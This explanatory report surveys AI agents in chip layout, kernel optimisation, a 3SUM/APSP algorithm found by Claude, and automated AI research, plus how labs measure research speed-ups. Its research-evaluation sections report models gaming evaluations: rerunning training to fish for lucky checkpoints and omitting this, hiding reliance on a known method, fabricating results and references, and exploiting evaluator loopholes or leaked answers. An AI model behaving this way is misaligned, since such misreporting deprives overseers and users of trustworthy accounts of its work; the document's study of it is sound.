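The best-known dispute about AI in chip design was over a simplified score used to judge layouts. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could place macros, the large blocks of a chip, in under six hours and match or beat human engineers. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, wrote an approving commentary for the journal but later withdrew it. When his group tried to reproduce the method in 2023, it often did worse than existing ones, including simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s. They also found that the simplified score it optimised correlated poorly with the quality of the finished layout. Google replied that Kahng's group had skipped the pre-training step and used far too little computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper and kept it, with an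 addendum.

Kahng's group now builds its own layout agents, described in *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026). EDA is electronic design automation, the software for designing chips. One system places macros with a model that can read images. The researchers wrote down rules that experts follow, such as lining up similar blocks and pushing them against the edges, and the agents apply those rules without training on each new design. The table compares complete layouts of two open processor designs. It lists lateness, which is how far signals miss the clock's deadline, first for the worst signal and then as a total over all late signals.

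| Design | Method | Wire length (mm) | Worst lateness (ps) | Total lateness (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | Human expert | 4,681 | 88 | 46.8 |
| Ariane | Commercial tool 1 | 4,057 | 154 | 196.5 |
| Ariane | Commercial tool 2 | 3,994 | 144 | 127.9 |
| Ariane | Open-source tool | 5,297 | 165 | 223.4 |
| Ariane | Agents | 4,424 | 81 | 32.7 |
| BlackParrot | Human expert | 25,916 | 97 | 321.9 |
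| BlackParrot | Commercial tool 1 | 23,144 | 144 | 356.2 |
| BlackParrot | Commercial tool 2 | 24,080 | 182 | 842.0 |
| BlackParrot | Open-source tool | 28,866 | 150 | 456.6 |
| BlackParrot | Agents | 26,987 | 88 | 139.7 |

The agents had the best timing on both designs. Ghose and colleagues also call them competitive on wire length, which seems generous for BlackParrot, where they came fourth of five and used 17% more wire than the better commercial tool. Power hardly differed between methods. The agents beat the human expert on worst lateness by only 7 to 9 picoseconds, which could be noise, since there is a single figure per method and design. The drop in BlackParrot's total lateness, from 321.9 to 139.7 nanoseconds, is less likely to be noise. All ten layouts miss the deadline, so none could run at the target clock speed as it stands.

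Other agents from the group rewrite the design software instead of the chip. They edit the placement code of OpenROAD, an open-source program that turns a hardware description into a layout, then compile each version and measure the placements it produces. The measure is a quick estimate of wire length, half the perimeter of the smallest box around each set of points that a wire must connect. The evolved code lowered this estimate and also shortened the actual wires after routing, on several combinations of designs and manufacturing technologies. But the baseline was OpenROAD's default code, so the evolved version may still be worse than commercial tools.

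A simpler kind of agent treats the software as a black box and only adjusts its settings. One, ORFS-agent, reached the same quality as Bayesian optimisation, a standard tuning method, in about 40% fewer attempts.

Running the full design process on every candidate would be too slow, so Ghose and colleagues propose a series of checks. A candidate must compile before it is simulated, and pass simulation and synthesis before it gets a trial layout. Only the few candidates that pass these checks go through the full process. They also want the scoring to put hard requirements first, so that no reduction in wiring can make up for a circuit that gives wrong answers. With a single combined score, an agent could do well by relaxing a constraint or worsening something that nobody measured.

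These systems remain separate. A human researcher might read about an idea, program it into the tool, test it on several chips and decide whether it helped. Ghose and colleagues write that no current agent does all of this, which they attribute more to missing infrastructure, such as memory that lasts for months, than to weak models.

### A processor redesigned in ten hours

The auto-arch-tournament project applied Karpathy's loop to a small processor. AI Beat (2026) describes the starting design as the kind of core students write in a graduate course. In each round, one agent suggested changes and another implemented them, with three attempts running in parallel. Each version had to pass formal verification and match a reference model in simulation. Software then laid it out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, and the evaluator scored it on CoreMark, a standard benchmark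 for small processors. In just under 10 hours, the agents tried 73 changes and the loop accepted 10. The score rose from 301 to 577 CoreMark iterations per second, a 92% increase.

The score is clock speed multiplied by work per cycle. Clock speed rose from 135 to 199 MHz, a gain of 47%. Work per cycle rose from about 2.23 to 2.90 iterations per million cycles, a gain of 30% that came partly from predicting jumps in the program. Moving division out of the main arithmetic unit into a slower unit of its own also roughly halved the number of logic elements the processor needed.

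The 30% gain is the more solid of the two. Layout software predicted the 199 MHz clock speed, and the developer was still waiting for a physical board when people discussed the project on the forum Hacker News. One commenter who had used that FPGA family said that designs above about 175 MHz had failed on his own hardware, and he suspected that most of the clock gains were noise from the layout software. If the real limit is 175 MHz, the new processor would reach about 507 iterations per second, which is still 69% better than the baseline.

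The developer conceded that the processor was "pretty much overfitted" to CoreMark. The jump predictors may help less on programs with other patterns of jumps, and the loop had no second benchmark to test this. He pointed out that the processor also does more work per cycle than VexRiscv, a well-optimised open-source core. AI Beat puts the difference at 13%. That advantage does not depend on the predicted clock speed, but it was also measured on CoreMark.

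The same commenter complained that the agent had spent its effort working around an unusually slow adder in that FPGA family. An engineer would have noticed the adder and bought a different chip, which the loop could not do.

*HWE Bench*, by fesens, is apparently a follow-up that has models design a processor from scratch and uses nearly the same scoring metric. GPT-5.5 scored 525, compared with a baseline of 283, and used 5,500 logic elements instead of 9,600.

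### OpenAI and AMD

Industrial chips are much harder for outsiders to judge. In November 2026, OpenAI reported gains of up to 14% on designs for AMD's graphics processors. The news article *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) adds that the work allegedly cut a year of chip development to less than five months.

PPA stands for power, performance and area. Designers often trade these against one another, such as by accepting a larger circuit to make it faster, so a single percentage does not show which of them improved. It also matters whether the 14% applies to one block or to the whole chip, because shrinking a block that takes up a tenth of the chip by 14% saves only 1.4% of the total area. The chip is not on sale yet, so buyers and reviewers cannot measure it.

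Still, this is a more demanding setting than a student processor. AMD's engineers and commercial tools had presumably already removed the obvious inefficiencies from a flagship product, and AMD has strong reasons to check a change before paying to manufacture it. If the gain remains in the finished chip, it will be better evidence than any of the academic results above. The claim about time is weaker because it depends on an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

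### Faster programs for graphics processors

Agents should be better suited to writing fast code than to designing chips, because they can run a program on the real hardware straight away. One of the better-documented cases is AlphaEvolve's work on FlashAttention, a widely used method that avoids slow memory accesses when computing attention in language models. Google runs it on graphics processors to serve one of its large models. Google's engineers usually leave the lowest-level code to a compiler, which had already optimised this program heavily, but AlphaEvolve edited the compiler's output directly.

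The attention program ran 32% faster than the compiler's own version for that model, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs ran 15% faster. Google took these measurements itself. It also compared each candidate's answers with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

The last step was worth taking. A few months earlier, the Japanese company Sakana AI had announced large speed-ups from a system that writes graphics-processor code, but it had to revise its claims after outsiders found that some of the programs exploited the evaluator.

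Even a real speed-up applies only to the part that someone measured. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine for Google's own AI chips 23% faster on average. Google uses the routine to train its Gemini models, but total training time fell by just 1% because most of that time goes to other work.

### Two hypotheses refuted

The most important result in this section is theoretical and has no practical value so far. The *3SUM* problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Checking every triple takes about *n*³ steps, but a simple method takes about *n*². It sorts the list and then, for each number, searches inwards from both ends for two others that cancel it. The *all-pairs shortest paths* problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the classic methods take about *n*³ steps.

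In October 2026, Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. The first states that no algorithm solves 3SUM in *n*^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and the second makes the same claim about APSP and *n*^(3−ε). *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proves that the exponents can be lowered from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. Decades of earlier work had found only savings that grow more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, and many researchers had come to assume that the exponents could not fall at all. In February 2026, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026), which Vassilevska Williams co-wrote, still called the 3SUM hypothesis a "long-standing barrier."

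Both problems reduce to a question about triangles in a network, and from there to a question about matrices. Suppose a network has two large groups of *N* points and a small middle group of *D* points. For certain pairs, one from each large group, we want to know how many middle points connect to both. If we write the connections on each side as a matrix of zeros and ones, called *X* and *Y*, then each answer is one entry of the product *XY*. Say we want *N*²/√*D* of the entries. There were two obvious ways to get them:

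- We can compute each wanted entry separately. Each takes about *D* steps, so the total is about *N*²√*D*.
- We can compute the entire product by fast matrix multiplication. This takes slightly more than *N*² steps, and most of the answers are of no use.

The new algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps, which is less than one step per entry of the full product. It starts from a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith. Like Strassen's, that method applies a small identity over and over, so the calculation branches like a tree and does its multiplications at the leaves. The new algorithm skips every branch that leads only to unwanted entries. This helps because each entry in Coppersmith's method has just one leaf to itself and shares all its others with many entries, so a sparse set of entries needs comparatively few leaves.

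Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this kind of pruning with other identities, but it hadn't worked. The pruning that works came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found an algorithm that makes the problem easier, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) in the session, with no human input.

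Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two researchers in September. The central algorithm in their paper is essentially Claude's, with changes to the presentation and numerical settings. Claude had also found its own link between the triangle problem and the matrix problem, but the researchers replaced it with links already in the literature. They extended the method to answer questions that arrive one at a time, used this to partly refute three more conjectures, and worked out many of the consequences. Claude helped with writing and checking throughout, and verified the main results in Lean after the paper was finished.

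The new algorithm would be slower than the old ones on any real input. If everything else were equal, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save 1.6% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers. Halving the steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The new algorithm also has constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as "enormous."

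This also means that a loop like AlphaEvolve's that scored programs by how fast they ran would have discarded the algorithm. The algorithm's advantage appears only in a proof about inputs of unlimited size. So the result is poor evidence for what quick automated evaluators can achieve, and better evidence that a model can do important research without one.

The new exponents are so close to the old ones partly because the links between problems, called *reductions*, lose some of the saving. Theorists built reductions to show that problems were hard, and for that purpose it did not matter how much of a saving they preserved. The reduction from the triangle problem to the matrix problem keeps half of the saving in the exponent. Another step keeps half of what remains for 3SUM and a third for APSP. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say the exponents can certainly be improved, and they left out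 some slightly better ones because the algorithms were much more complicated.

For theory, any fixed improvement is enough, because the same reductions carry it to other problems. Years earlier, Vassilevska Williams and Williams had shown in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that either APSP and a family of related problems can all be solved in fewer than *n*³ steps, in this strict sense, or none of them can. All of them now can, and the list has grown to include tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare the folded shapes of RNA molecules.

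For some other problems, researchers had shown that a fast algorithm would also give a fast one for 3SUM, and took this as evidence that no such algorithm exists. That evidence is gone, but the problems have not become any easier, because the reduction does not work in the other direction. One of them is deciding whether any three of *n* points in a plane lie on a line. The best known method still takes about *n*² steps, and whether a faster one exists is an open question again.

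## Research where no ready-made score exists

Most of the agents described so far could measure their work as they went, and the rest had a precise mathematical statement to prove. Many research questions come with no such measure or statement. If someone asks for a better way to train language models, or why an existing way fails, no program can check whether the answer is both new and sound. Anyone testing whether agents can do end-to-end research must therefore first decide what would count as success.

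Researchers tried several measures in 2026, and many of them reduce an agent's work to a single grade. That grade combines four abilities: having an idea, carrying it out, judging the evidence and reporting it fairly. An agent can be good at one and bad at another. In one study below, agents mistook thousands of software errors for a scientific finding, which is a failure of judgement even if they reported exactly what they believed. In another, agents knew that their gains came from luck but presented them as progress.

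### Matching a method the models had never seen

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a test called InnovationEval around a recently published method. In October, Owen and Bye (2026) reported the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*.

The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a January 2026 paper. It is used in *post-training*, the stage that turns a general text predictor into a more capable model. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for code or mathematics, the model attempts a problem and receives one number, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. That number gives little hint about which part of a long answer went wrong. A failed program often also produces an error message, which SDPO uses. The model re-evaluates its attempt with the message added to its input, and assigns different probabilities to each word. Training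 then moves the model's original probabilities towards these better-informed ones, so each word gets its own correction without a stronger teacher model.

Epoch asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (about 16 days on an eight-GPU machine) and no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. Any new technique with a gain comparable to SDPO's would have counted.

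The result is a share of SDPO's gain:

(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

On a generous reading, Sol reached 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, Sol's share dropped to 15%. Even that gain was probably not a discovery, because Sol seems to have achieved it by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

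Both models claimed more than this. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that the score would rise by chance. Both recognised this in their transcripts. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the metrics, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably *reward hacking*, raising a score in a way that does not serve the purpose of the task, although they can't say how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Few of the statements were false, but people had to check every result before they could rely on any.

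While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch could no longer use them to test discovery, but their runs did show whether a model can implement an idea it already knows. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO when it described its method, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of these attempts matched the original.

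InnovationEval's main weakness is that it uses a single target paper. SDPO may be unusually hard to find or implement, and two models' attempts at one problem don't show how often agents would succeed across machine learning. Epoch also chose a published method that it knew had worked. Most human researchers who tried to beat a strong baseline with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet would presumably not come up with SDPO either, so a model that falls short of it is not necessarily worse than a typical researcher. The test also stops being useful quickly, as happened with Astra and Fable 5.1.

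Testing agents on unpublished papers avoids the last problem. In a set of "shadow evaluations", agents received the research questions from two unpublished papers, and the people who had spent months on those papers graded the agents' answers. According to the trade publication R&D World, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate check on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and had six days, a $3,000 budget for the models and open web access. The researchers state their conclusion in the title of their essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, that the graders knew an AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach, and that they themselves are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI.

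### Having an idea

In a much larger trial, 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked on many questions at once. For twelve weeks, they shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another. Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors described the results in November in *A Society of AI Scientists*, on the preprint platform alphaXiv. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets but were supposed to leave coding, debugging and editing to the agents (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough for other agents to check the results by running the code.

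The study compared 202 of the agents' papers with 202 similar preprints that people wrote in the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models read the full texts without author information and scored them on a ten-point scale. Torres (2026) refers to these models simply as "raters" in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track.

| Quality | Agents' average minus humans' average |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
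| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) is therefore too broad in concluding that the agents "produced more rigorous scientific research than humans".

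The gap in novelty was much larger in a second comparison, which covered the agents' most popular subject, continual learning. This is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The study compared 125 agent papers on the subject with 166 human papers accepted by leading conferences. It found that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' papers, and 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11%. Most of the agents' papers only diagnosed a problem in a test setup that the agents had built themselves.

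This comparison favours the human papers, because conferences choose papers partly for their novelty and nobody had filtered the agents' work in the same way. The comparison with ordinary preprints avoids that bias, but it relies on two language models to judge novelty.

Other studies support the same conclusion. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to machine learning tasks, each the best of an agent's three attempts. Most combined established techniques, and only three, or 1.2%, still counted as novel after a manual review. When agents did depart from standard techniques, they were more often exploiting a loophole in the evaluation than using a new approach that worked. However, the tasks rewarded high scores, and known techniques are often the safest way to get them. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave agents research context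 comparable to what human researchers had for 152 prominent conference papers, and found that the agents often failed to reach the same key decisions. This is weaker evidence, because a different decision may be just as good.

Agents also seem to try less varied approaches when they can see each other's scores. In controlled trials within the Society study, agents that saw the scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. Newcomers with different approaches did break several plateaus in the quantum circuit contest, which also had a public leaderboard, but people were choosing many of the directions there.

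Models can have original ideas, as Claude's algorithm for the problem behind 3SUM shows. But in mathematics, a proof settles whether an idea works, so a model can discard bad ideas without relying on ambiguous experiments. Agents in machine learning may lack a good way to tell good ideas from bad ones as much as they lack ideas.

### What changes when people supply the score

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger positive case. Its system worked on model architectures, training data and learning algorithms, but people set each task, the baseline and the scoring script in advance. The work was therefore score optimisation, but a demanding kind, because testing one candidate means training a whole model for tens or hundreds of GPU-hours.

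In each round, the system picks some earlier attempts from its database and looks up related notes from the scientific literature. For the architecture task, it started with about 150 notes from 100 papers. A language model then writes a new program and explains the reasoning behind it. Quick tests can reject a flawed program before the full run. After the run, a separate component called the analyser reads the full logs and writes a short report on what happened and why, which the system can consult in later rounds. A score alone would show that a candidate failed, but not what to change next.

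The architecture task was to improve linear attention, a form of attention whose computing needs grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Over 1,773 rounds, the system produced 1,350 candidates, of which 105 beat DeltaNet, a design by human researchers. The best beat it by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain from a recent human improvement. A new procedure for cleaning training data raised the average benchmark score by 3.96 points. New reinforcement learning algorithms beat GRPO, a widely used method, by up to 11.67 points on AIME24, or about three and a half more correct answers on a benchmark of only 30 competition problems.

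The last task resembles the one that Fable 5 and Sol failed, and the different outcomes probably have several causes. ASI-Evolve started with a digest of the relevant literature and a ready-made way to rank its attempts. Its headline figures also come from the best of many candidates on the most favourable benchmarks, whereas Epoch excluded gains from repeated runs and slower training. Still, 105 designs beat the baseline, which is hard to attribute to luck alone. The results suggest that agents can find and implement useful ideas in machine learning once people have decided how to judge them.

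The ScientistTwo system supposedly needs people only to name the problem. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) reports that the system chooses its own baselines, forms hypotheses, runs the experiments and writes the paper, and that its solutions consistently beat the best human methods. Its papers also received higher average ratings than human ones, but the ratings came from AI reviewers, which a study called ResearchArena gives good reason to distrust.

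### Carrying it out

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, in which three coding agents received a broad subject, such as computer vision or operating systems, and brief guidelines. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each had to choose an idea, run the experiments, write a paper and refine its own work. Each agent attempted each of 13 subjects three times, and together they produced 117 papers at about $9 apiece.

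An automated reviewer first scored the papers without access to the code. The three agents then reviewed every paper with the code and logs, and two of the researchers inspected each one by hand. In the table, an *underpowered* experiment is one too small to support a conclusion, for instance because it uses a single small dataset or a single random seed.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
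| Review score, paper only (out of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Review score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Papers that contradicted the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

Judged on the paper alone, Claude Code looked as good as a human researcher. The same reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to papers that the machine learning conference ICLR had accepted in 2025, and 5.34 to papers it had rejected. All three agents' scores fell once reviewers could see the code. Zhang and Wang's team concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

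Experimental rigour got the lowest marks. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but never ran many of them, probably because it spent only 4.1 hours on the whole project. Claude Code planned about 11 and spent 13 hours. Codex planned fewer than six, which left little evidence for a broader claim, though it often acknowledged this by calling its work a pilot study. All three tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their papers mentioned newer ones.

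Faster GPUs did not help Codex, whose average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when the researchers reran it with a matched budget. They blame experimental design rather than a shortage of computing power. The InnovationEval models that already knew about SDPO and still couldn't match it are further evidence that carrying out an idea is a separate bottleneck. But ASI-Evolve shows that agents can complete long and expensive experiments when given the procedure, so I would call their ability to carry out ideas uneven rather than weak.

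### Judging the evidence

Without an evaluator, someone has to interpret the results, and the agents were worst at this. They were good at the narrower task of checking reported findings against the underlying data. In the Society study, a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files, and agents that recomputed headline findings from those files reproduced every claim they tested.

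Agent reviewers were generally more reliable the more they looked at code. One laboratory founded a Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts were broken, an objection from such a referee would raise the probability that a draft was broken from 50% to 52%.

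During an outage, the journal's agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

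Another editor turned 276 criticisms from referees into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees had therefore noticed many real problems but could not tell from the text which ones mattered.

ResearchArena's text-only reviewer had similar trouble. The researchers judged from its reviews that it would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those it rejected. Human reviewers' scores separated the two groups far more clearly, partly because those scores had helped decide which papers got in. In the Society study, all 21 text-only judges failed a basic check that used papers with scrambled words. The two Gemini models that compared agent and human preprints also read only text, so their scores, including the flattering ones for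 rigour, deserve the same caution.

Even with correct numbers, agents often drew the wrong conclusion. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. A small experiment can miss a real effect, so the right conclusion is often that the experiment was too small to tell. Agents made a cruder mistake with the software errors mentioned earlier. A service had refused thousands of their requests because they were sending too many, and they plotted the refusals as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

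### Reporting it fairly

The agents differed far more in honesty than in the other abilities. Kimi Code's papers contradicted their own code or results 15 times as often as Codex's did, though both agents had the same subjects and guidelines. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code fabricated results only occasionally, generally when an experiment had failed.

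Rewards and working habits seem to matter as well. In the first laboratory of the Society study, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections, often within hours. Agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Across the whole project, only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. By contrast, the two agents in InnovationEval were told to beat a baseline, and both disguised their failure to do so.

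This makes unfair reporting look easier to fix than poor judgement, though no laboratory has fully fixed it. The agents' own journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. Agents also can't correct conclusions they don't know are wrong, so some unfair reporting will remain as long as they misread their evidence.

### Faster progress than the studies can follow

These studies tested models that were soon out of date. In the older *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code attempted four research ideas and failed at three, sometimes declaring success despite obvious failures. ResearchArena's models date from early 2026, and several newer generations have appeared since. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and think today's models do far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have.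 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models at the evaluation group METR and reach a similar conclusion in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and graphic design. In an early trial, AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The later trial used a larger collection of tasks, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the improvement is probably real. Even so, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

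The reply is strongest for carrying out experiments, where better coding and the ability to work on a task for longer should help directly. It is less clear that judgement improves at the same rate. Astra's higher score on InnovationEval does not settle this, because Astra had probably seen the answer. A fairer test would give the newest models target papers that are missing from their training data, and use enough papers to average out the luck of choosing any one. Epoch plans to expand the test and run it again.

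## How much faster research has become

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies released figures about their own research that measure different things, so they can all be right even though they seem to contradict one another. OpenAI's agents were working three times as many hours as its researchers. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years, but the company put its overall research speed-up at less than twofold. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

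### Four meanings of pace

*Activity* is the amount of work being done, such as agent hours, lines of code or experiments. *Success on delegated tasks* is how often agents complete the tasks people give them. *Research output* is the number of findings that hold up, such as training methods that still help in an independent retest. *Progress* is change in what the field can do, such as how capable the best model is or how much computing power it takes to match last year's best model.

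Each of these can rise without the next one rising. Suppose a team trying to train a model with less computing power confirms two improvements a month, which together cut the computing power needed by 5%.

- The team assigns four agents to every bug instead of one. Activity quadruples, but if all four misread the bug in the same way, they fix no more bugs than before.
- Better agents then fix twice as many bugs. If the team spends most of its time deciding which ideas deserve a large training run, it still confirms two improvements a month.
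- Later the team confirms four improvements a month, but it has used up the easy ones and each new one saves half as much. Output has doubled, and the requirement still falls by 5% a month.

Measuring a speed-up also requires a baseline. If we compare this year's rate of research with last year's, the difference includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Comparing it with the rate the same people would reach this year without AI isolates the effect of AI, but nobody can observe that rate directly.

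### Agent hours and delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation as of mid-August. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

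The 3.1 figure measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that it equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day and includes agents launched by other agents. An hour spent on a dead end counts as much as an hour spent solving the problem, so the figure does not mean that agents do three times as much research as people.

Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level in August, in data going back to January 2025. But OpenAI's researchers had much more computing power by then, which would have let them run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

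AI agents' success on tasks delegated by researchers has risen quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the share of tasks agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, which suggests that the agents still need a good deal of supervision. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

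The trend in success rates is hard to interpret. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the trend understates agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder work as agents get better, and overstates it if they learn which tasks agents do well or how to describe a task clearly.

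Success also varies widely with the type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a model after training. A company that needs both kinds of work will therefore speed up less than the 79% figure alone suggests.

OpenAI also sorted the text that agents produced by type of research work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that ranges from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. Text volume probably understates planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, but the pattern fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research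 priorities.

A drop in requests for help at OpenAI is some of the best evidence that agents save people time. Several teams there held office hours for researchers who were stuck on an experiment, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people.

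The November report lists lines of code and experiments under "outputs", alongside a capability index. Only the index measures progress as defined above, since code and experiments are activity.

### How much of the research Claude leads

According to Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and the typical engineer there merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Starting from the same figure, METR still concludes in a note that Anthropic's researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive.

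Claude has also improved on the hardest and least specified coding tasks, succeeding 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In a recurring test, Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. But that test has a fast and reliable evaluator, so its results are weak evidence about research that lacks one.

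In September, Anthropic proposed measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The first measure depends on who makes the decisions. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes a stage at which AI "collaborates" with people and a later one at which "AI leads", making more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

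The ratings are Anthropic's own, though the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the data and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.) The forecast implies that Claude did not yet lead the research in 2026.

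None of this directly measures speed. A project led by Claude could take as long as it would have under a person, and a project led by people could finish in half the time because agents did the coding.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

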